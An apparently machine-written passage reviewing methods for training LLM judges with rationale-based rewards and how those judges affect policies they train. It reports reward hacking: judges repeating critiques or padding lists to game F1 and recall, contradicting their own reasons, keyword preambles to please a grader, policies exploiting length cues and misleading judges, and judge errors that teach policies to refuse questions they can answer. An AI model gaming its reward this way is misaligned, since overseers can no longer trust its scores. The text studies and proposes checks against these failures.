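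R-Align changed the rationales much more than the verdicts. The next table shows spurious correctness, the share of right verdicts whose rationale the meta-judge rejects.

| Judge and benchmark | Before training | Outcome-only | R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 24.6% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| 8B, PPE-Preference | 45.2% | 47.4% | 34.9% |
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
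| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 29.0% | 14.6% |
| 14B, PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 45.7% | 26.9% |

Even the 8B judge, whose accuracy barely changed, gave reasons that matched the references more often. This shows that a judge can learn to write better rationales without becoming better at choosing.

When Sun and colleagues retested the 8B R-Align judge, it averaged 60.7% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, almost the same as their own outcome-only Qwen3-8B at 60.9%. The two judges were trained on different data with different methods, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that R-Align's better rationales brought no large gain in accuracy. Scores also vary widely between studies. Another judge, RewardAnything-8B, scored 71.7% on RM-Bench in Sun and colleagues' tests and 83.1% in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*.

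Sun and colleagues also report that their method raised consistent accuracy, meaning accuracy in both orders of presentation, by up to 14.8 points over the untrained models, without any training on swapped answers. On JudgeBench, where they also report this measure for outcome-only training on the same data, their method's advantage over that training was 3.7 points for Qwen3-8B and 3.5 for Llama-3.1-8B.

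### A small gain outside the training domain

The hybrid reward raised rationale consistency on HelpSteer3-Atomic from 0.251 to 0.372. On the creative-writing pairs, which came from different annotators, it rose only from 0.239 to 0.253. Outcome-only training had lowered the creative-writing score, so the hybrid reward's main benefit outside its training domain was preventing that decline.

The judge may have learned more about what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention than about how to find important faults. Duplicated data could also have inflated the larger gain. Hong and colleagues cleaned HelpSteer3 and found that about 918 of 1,553 validation pairs were identical to pairs in the training set. A judge rewarded for matching human reasons on a training pair has an unfair advantage if the same pair appears in the test.

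This would affect any study that trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on its validation set without removing the duplicates. It would also favor rationale rewards over outcome-only training, because the outcome-only judge was never rewarded based on the human reasons. R-Align's improvements on RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference are about as large, and duplicates within HelpSteer3 can't explain them.

The hybrid reward also changed the kinds of reasons the judge gave. Single-sided praise, which outcome-only training had made far more common, fell to 0.05% of reasons, while reasons that cite specific evidence rose to 98.7%. Because the checklists contain only faults, the reward would discourage even accurate, specific praise.

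RM-NLHF changed the judge's vocabulary in a similar direction. Its critiques of the HelpSteer3 validation pairs contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the outcome-only judge. "Incorrect" and "unusable" appeared more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. More varied and critical language is a good sign, but a judge can call an answer incorrect without finding an error.

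### Learning from the annotator's words directly

In September 2026, Hong and colleagues proposed a method based on self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed version of itself. The method needs neither a meta-judge nor a reward. The student sees the question and the two answers. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the same model, also sees the annotator's rationale, which is usually one or two sentences long.

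The student writes a judgment, and at every token, training moves its next-token probabilities toward the teacher's. In one example, the annotator praised an answer for what it "correctly includes". Where the student was about to name its criteria, its probability was spread over several options, while the teacher gave "Correctness" a probability of 97%. The choice of criterion thus gets its own training signal, unlike in outcome-only training.

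In the paper's title, "position-selective" self-distillation refers to the position of tokens in the judge's output, not the order of the answers. Hong and colleagues swapped the order of the answers between passes through the data in every run, including the outcome-only one, so their comparison doesn't show whether self-distillation reduces position bias.

The method selects tokens by their entropy shift:

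entropy shift = entropy of the student's prediction − entropy of the teacher's prediction

Entropy measures uncertainty, so the shift is positive where the rationale makes the teacher more certain than the student, as in the "Correctness" example, and negative where it makes the teacher less certain. For example, when judging a story, one student assigned 83% probability to "Originality" as a criterion. The annotator had stressed "factually verifiable" details, so the teacher spread its probability over "Correctness", "Fidelity" and other words.

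Hong and colleagues suspect that the positive cases teach the student to memorize particular words, while the negative ones leave it several suitable criteria to choose from. They therefore ignore the 70% of tokens with the highest shift and train on the rest. The table gives average accuracy on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

| Training | 4B judge | 30B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 76.1% | 80.3% |
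| Self-distillation on all tokens | 77.7% | 80.2% |
| Self-distillation on a random 30% of tokens | 77.8% | 79.6% |
| Self-distillation on the 30% with the highest shift | 78.4% | 79.2% |
| Self-distillation on the 30% with the lowest shift | 79.0% | 82.5% |

The choice of which tokens to train on matters a good deal for the larger judge. For the smaller judge, training on the highest-shift tokens also beat training on all tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the highest-shift tokens mainly encourage memorization.

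The benefit depends on the task. Besides the gain on chat reported earlier, the 30B judge improved from 71.8% to 79.2% on factuality in RewardBench 2, but it fell from 87.4% to 84.2% on mathematics and from 92.4% to 88.4% on safety in the same benchmark. A short human comment seems most useful when the judge has to work out which criterion matters. When the criterion is obvious, rewarding the right verdict may be enough.

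Hong and colleagues also replaced the human rationales with detailed scoring guides written by Claude Opus 4.8. The guides were about 7.7 times as long, but the 4B judge scored 77.7% with them and 79.0% with the human rationales. The annotators briefly stated the deciding reason, whereas the guides may have added criteria that had little to do with the label.

### Ways in which the rewards failed

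*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* describes an attempt to reward the reasons alone. The judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons. Because the reward didn't depend on the verdict, the judge could list the annotators' complaints about answer A, choose A anyway, and still earn full credit.

Wang and colleagues tried a less extreme change, giving the bonus for good critiques even when the verdict was wrong. Average accuracy on the seven benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, and the similarity between the judge's critiques and the human ones stopped rising or declined late in training.

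They also tried recall in place of F1. The judge learned to write a very large number of critiques, because each one was another chance to match a human point and critiques that matched nothing weren't penalized. Its reward rose while its benchmark scores fell. Recall had been the most accurate measure in one version of the 49-example test, where it agreed with the human labels on 46 critiques. But the judge that wrote those critiques had no incentive to exploit recall, so the test couldn't reveal this weakness.

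F1 discourages long lists because irrelevant points lower precision, but late in a long training run, the judge also avoided this penalty by repeating identical critiques. Suppose it makes six points, two of which match two of the human's four. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.40, too low for the bonus. If it states each matching point three times and the grader counts every repetition, six of its ten points match. Precision rises to 0.60 and F1 to 0.55, high enough for the bonus. Wang and colleagues responded by instructing the grader to check for repeated arguments first.

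The hybrid reward gives no credit for repetition, because each human reason can match only one of the judge's. But average precision has a weakness similar to recall's, because adding a reason to the end of the list doesn't lower the score if it's irrelevant and raises it if it happens to match. The researchers fixed the length of the list when testing judges but not when training them. They don't report that the judge exploited this, but limiting the list's length during training would be a sensible precaution.

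### What the extra supervision costs

RM-NLHF's additional grading raised the time for one training step from 156 to 196 seconds for the 7B judge and from 655 to 766 seconds for the 32B judge, increases of 26% and 17%. These times apply when grading runs while the judge is still generating other rollouts. If the two run one after the other, the steps take 289 and 874 seconds. Training also incurs fees for GPT-5-mini.

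Lai and colleagues found Gemini 3 Pro too expensive to call for every rollout, so they used the open model GPT-OSS-120B as the meta-judge during training. Measured against Gemini's decisions, its F1 scores were 90.7% on RewardBench 2, 83.5% on HelpSteer3 and 84.3% on PPE-Preference. When the two disagree, the judge earns a reward for a rationale that Gemini would reject, or misses a reward for one that Gemini would accept.

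Obtaining good reference explanations is the larger obstacle. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* argues that collecting human reasons adds little work, since asking annotators to explain their decisions is already good practice, but it still names the need for high-quality annotation as its main limitation. Lai and colleagues had Gemini write most of their training references from the labels. This is cheap, but it trains the judge to reproduce Gemini's explanations, even when the label is wrong.

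### Learning to please the meta-judge

Rewarding reasons makes a new shortcut possible, because the judge may learn which wording the meta-judge accepts instead of learning to find faults. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives an example from a system that automatically rewrites a model's prompt to raise the model's scores. The grader of the model's rationales gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the system made the model begin every rationale with a stock preamble full of them. The scores rose although the preamble contained nothing about the case.

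The same study shows why agreement on a small validation set is weak evidence that a grader is reliable. A grader tuned until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a 15-item subset agreed on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. The checks on the graders for RM-NLHF and R-Align used 49 and 53 examples, and both used critiques from judges that had not yet been trained against those graders.

Developers can watch for this problem during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which concerns models trained on scoring guides, grades the same outputs every 20 steps with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another model family. If the gap between the two scores widens, the model is probably learning to suit the training judge, whereas a constant gap may only mean that one judge is more lenient. The study also tracks the share of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied but the stronger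 judge rejects. Both measures would work for a meta-judge that grades rationales.

The published experiments have some of this protection. The hybrid-reward experiment used a Qwen model to match reasons during training and DeepSeek-R1 to measure the result, so the improvement doesn't depend on one grader's quirks. R-Align also changed graders, from GPT-OSS-120B to Gemini 3 Pro. But Lai and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-120B for its agreement with Gemini, and the references in both training and testing came from Gemini, so some of the fall in spurious correctness could come from the trained judge imitating Gemini's explanations more closely.

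Changing the grader doesn't test whether the judge bases its verdicts on the reasons it gives. A judge could choose the longer answer and then write what an annotator would have said in that answer's favor, and all three rewards would give it full credit whenever the longer answer was better. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the hybrid reward, which also improved accuracy, because better justifications alone would not improve the verdicts. R-Align's 8B judge is more worrying because its rationales improved but its accuracy didn't. Running the padding and truncation tests described earlier on that judge and its outcome-only counterpart would show whether it relies less on length or only describes the same choices more convincingly.

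## Testing the judge as a trainer of other models

On a benchmark, a judge compares answers that already exist. When developers use the judge as a reward, the model in training (the policy) writes the answers, and training moves it toward whatever the judge prefers. A shortcut that barely lowers the judge's benchmark score can therefore do serious harm when the judge is used to train a policy.

Suppose a judge reads 900 of 1,000 benchmark pairs carefully and picks the longer answer in the other 100, where the two answers are closest in quality. If the longer answer is better in 60 of those 100, this rule slightly raises the judge's score, by 10 pairs over random guessing. When the judge is used to train a policy, it compares several answers the policy has written to the same prompt. Many of these will be about equally good, so length decides far more of the verdicts. The policy can also lengthen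 an answer more easily than correct it. As it adds padding, longer answers stop being better, but the judge continues to reward them.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows how closely a policy can follow such a preference. The policy was rewarded using another model's scores, which favored short answers, and its responses became 35.2% shorter. With the strongest correction for length, they became 33.6% longer. Two weaker corrections changed response length by −4.2% and +12.8%.

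### Equal benchmark scores, opposite results

Lai and colleagues trained the same Qwen3-8B policy with two judges. One, RRM-32B, is a specialized judge trained by reinforcement learning to match preference labels. The other, Qwen3-14B, is a general-purpose model with no extra training as a judge. The two judges were almost equally accurate on three judge benchmarks, but RRM-32B had much higher spurious correctness, the share of right verdicts with a rejected rationale.

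| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

For each training prompt, another model wrote a reference answer in advance. The policy earned +1 if the judge preferred its answer to the reference and −1 otherwise. It also earned −1 if its answer was longer than the reference by more than a set limit, which fell from 60% for short references to 40% for long ones. The policy therefore couldn't gain reward by writing ever longer answers, whichever judge it had.

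In periodic tests of general ability, science and mathematics, coding, and instruction following, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The reward alone would not have revealed this difference, because it rose steadily in both runs.

Lai and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to exploit the superficial cues behind RRM-32B's verdicts. This is plausible, but the judges also differ in size, training and origin. *RewardBench 2* (2025), the study that introduced the benchmark, found that some reward models with high benchmark scores did poorly as trainers when they came from a different base model than the policy or were trained on different prompts. Unlike RRM-32B, Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy, which could account for part of the gap.

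### Outcome-only and rationale-trained judges compared

A fairer comparison uses judges that started from the same model and were trained on the same pairs. Lai and colleagues trained the Qwen3-8B policy with their outcome-only judges, with R-Align judges (rewarded only when both verdict and rationale were right), and with the untrained models that both kinds of judge started from. The table shows the policy's scores.

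| Test of the policy | Before training | Untrained 8B judge | Outcome-only 8B | R-Align 8B | Untrained 14B judge | Outcome-only 14B | R-Align 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.6 | 77.7 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 67.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 64.2 | 64.1 | 64.8 | 67.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 60.9 | 59.7 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 59.5 | 57.1 | 60.3 |
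| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.8 | 48.8 | 47.4 | 51.5 | 50.5 | 50.1 | 49.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 32.0 | 35.0 | 30.3 | 26.9 | 29.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| WildBench (chat) | 72.8 | 79.4 | 84.3 | 89.2 | 83.7 | 88.1 | 92.6 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (chat) | 26.5 | 46.6 | 53.1 | 59.5 | 51.0 | 55.9 | 60.2 |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 42.9 | 52.8 | 55.0 | 51.7 | 58.6 | 51.7 | 55.7 |
| **Average** | 53.9 | 58.1 | 57.6 | 59.7 | 59.1 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

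The R-Align judges produced better policies on average at both sizes, by 2.1 and 2.3 points. At 8B, the policy trained with the outcome-only judge scored more than 3 points higher on both IFBench and MultiChallenge. At 14B, the outcome-only judge's policy did slightly better on LiveCodeBench, and the two policies tied on IFBench.

The outcome-only 8B judge also produced a slightly worse policy than the untrained 8B judge, although training had made the judge more accurate on RewardBench 2. At 14B, outcome-only training brought an improvement of just 0.3 points. Most of the policy's improvement therefore didn't depend on training the judge.

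The policy scored lower on the first five tests, where a program can check the answers, whichever judge it was trained with. Its average on them fell from 57.8 before training to 53.7 with the outcome-only 8B judge and 55.4 with R-Align 8B, and to 55.8 and 57.0 with their 14B counterparts. All the net improvement in the overall average came from the three conversational tests, where language models grade the answers. With the R-Align judges, the policy lost less on the first group and gained more on the second than with the outcome-only judges. These differences are reported without confidence intervals or repeated training runs, so a 2-point gap in the overall average could be partly chance.

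If the gap is real, the 8B R-Align judge must have learned more than how to justify the same choices better, even though its rationales improved while its benchmark accuracy hardly changed. The policy's reward depends only on the judge's verdicts, so better rationales couldn't have helped the policy unless they came with different verdicts on its answers.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports a similar comparison with its two 30-billion-parameter judges. The policy was a model of the same size with a little supervised training, and the test was Arena-Hard v2. On creative writing, the policy scored 41.1% before reinforcement learning, 62.0% after training with the outcome-only judge and 69.1% after training with the hybrid-reward judge. The confidence intervals for the two trained policies don't overlap. On hard prompts, the scores in the same order were 12.6%, 19.1% and 21.2%, and the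 intervals for the trained policies overlap.

The paper's explanation is that creative-writing prompts often contain requirements, such as a word limit, that a careless judge doesn't check. That fits the earlier example of the ads, whose length o3-mini never checked. But Arena-Hard's grader is also a language model, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that models trained against reasoning judges can learn to win by misleading both those judges and other judge models. A higher Arena-Hard score is therefore weaker evidence of better writing than the same result from human readers would be.

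### Predicting the policy's score from the judge's

Lai and colleagues also calculated how well a judge's label accuracy and the stricter measure that also requires an accepted rationale each predict the average score of the policy the judge trains.

| Judge benchmark | Correlation with label accuracy | Correlation with right verdict and accepted rationale |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
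| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 |

These correlations are based on only seven judges, RRM-32B and the six in the previous table. With so few, the 95% confidence interval on HelpSteer3 runs from about −0.5 to 0.9 for label accuracy and from about 0.7 to 0.99 for the stricter measure.

The contrast also depends heavily on one judge, RRM-32B. The printed correlations imply that the policy trained with it averaged about 54.8, far below the others. Without RRM-32B, the HelpSteer3 correlation for label accuracy rises from 0.37 to 0.81, while the stricter measure's falls from 0.95 to 0.90. The stricter measure still predicts policy performance better on all three benchmarks, but among the remaining six judges, label accuracy is a much better predictor than the correlation across all seven suggests.

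The correlation also doesn't show that sound reasons cause better policies. Greater capability may lead a judge both to write better reasons and to give better verdicts on unfamiliar answers. The six Qwen judges come from just two starting models, so they aren't six independent cases.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small policies with prompted judges that checked answers against scoring guides, then had a separate, stronger model score the policies. Judges that gave the verdict before the critique produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, even though a critique written after the verdict can't influence it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes the critique first, errors in the critique can lead to a wrong verdict.

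With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings from 0 to 10 agreed with the reference verdicts less often than true-or-false verdicts did in all four settings tested, yet produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produce fewer ties, so GRPO can learn from more groups of answers. Many of the differences between policies were small, but they show that a judge's accuracy isn't the only property that matters in training.

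### Which errors the policy inherits

A policy doesn't copy all of its judge's mistakes. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs with two policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The policies answered short factual questions, earning 1 if the grader accepted the answer, 0 if it rejected it and 0.5 for "I don't know". Yue and Vance then tested them on new questions and calculated how far each type of grading error carried over:

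transfer = effect on new questions ÷ effect on training questions

| Grading error | Transfer |
|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers chosen by an arbitrary rule that no model could detect | 0.01 |
| Accepting wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Accepting wrong answers that all the judges accept | 0.26 |
| Accepting long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejecting right answers to certain types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

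When a judge accepts a wrong answer to one question, the policy mostly memorizes that answer for that question. A preference for long answers spreads to other questions because the policy can lengthen its answer to any question. In the experiment on length, the grader accepted 80% of wrong answers with at least five words, and the policies gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This suggests that mistakes that follow a length shortcut are more dangerous than the same number of scattered mistakes.

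A judge that rejects correct answers to one type of question can make the policy it trains refuse that type even more widely than the judge's verdicts would suggest. The Llama policy correctly answered 12 training questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and one strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the policy said "I don't know" to 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, though it could still name 94% of them when the researchers blocked that reply. In a separate test, the researchers took a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key and changed only its verdicts on those 12 questions. Refusals on new questions of this type rose from 5% to 90%.

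A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the problem, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. Overall accuracy and the overall rate of "I don't know" didn't reveal it, because both were similar under an equally strict grader that rejected right answers at random.

These judges returned a probability that a single answer was correct, without writing reasons, and the answers were only a few words long, so the results may not carry over fully to pairwise judges of open-ended writing. But they show that you can't predict the damage from a judge's error rate without also knowing whether the errors follow a pattern.

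### An acceptance procedure

**A developer can run a small training experiment first.** The developer trains a small policy with the new judge on prompts that have known answers, and hides those answers from the judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports such runs of 150 to 250 steps on school mathematics problems. With one 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of a small policy's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Across twelve pairings of judge and policy, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted typically rose 30% of the way from its starting value to 100% within 13 to 49 steps.

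Two extra runs help interpret the result. One uses the untrained version of the judge, to check whether training the judge helped. The other rewards the policy for answers that are actually correct. In Wang's experiments, that reward raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but brought the smaller one no clear gain, so the judges alone couldn't explain why the smaller policy failed to improve.

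**An independent evaluator should track the policy's progress.** Every 10 steps or so, the developer scores the policy's answers to a fixed set of new prompts. Answer keys and software tests are best where they exist. For open-ended prompts, the evaluator can be a stronger model from another family, with people checking a sample. That model should have played no part in training the judge or writing its reference reasons. If the judge's reward keeps rising while the independent score stalls or falls, the judge isn't ready for a full run.

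**Length and format are worth tracking.** Useful measures include the median length, the share of answers that hit the length limit, the use of headings and lists, the language of the reply, and refusals by type of question. A different paper also called *Judging the Judges*, about rewards based on scoring guides, shows how much longer answers can become during training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, 97% of the policy's answers to medical questions reached a 4,000-character limit after training, compared with 4.2% before. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the policy's score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. GPT-4o-mini also did the final scoring, so the score comparison lacks an independent evaluator.

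Format should be tested separately because a policy can improve in most respects and still get worse at answering in the form a task requires. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, trained a policy with a judge that scored 90.8% on RM-Bench. The policy gained 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench but lost 24 to 38 points on tests that ask for a short phrase from a text, because it put the phrase in a sentence. When asked to translate into English, it used the English alphabet only 24.5% of the time, down from 98.6%.

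A correction for length needs testing in the same way. When Raj and colleagues rewarded the shortest reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score improved. They settled on a penalty that applies only above a generous limit, so shortening the reasoning below that limit does not increase the reward.
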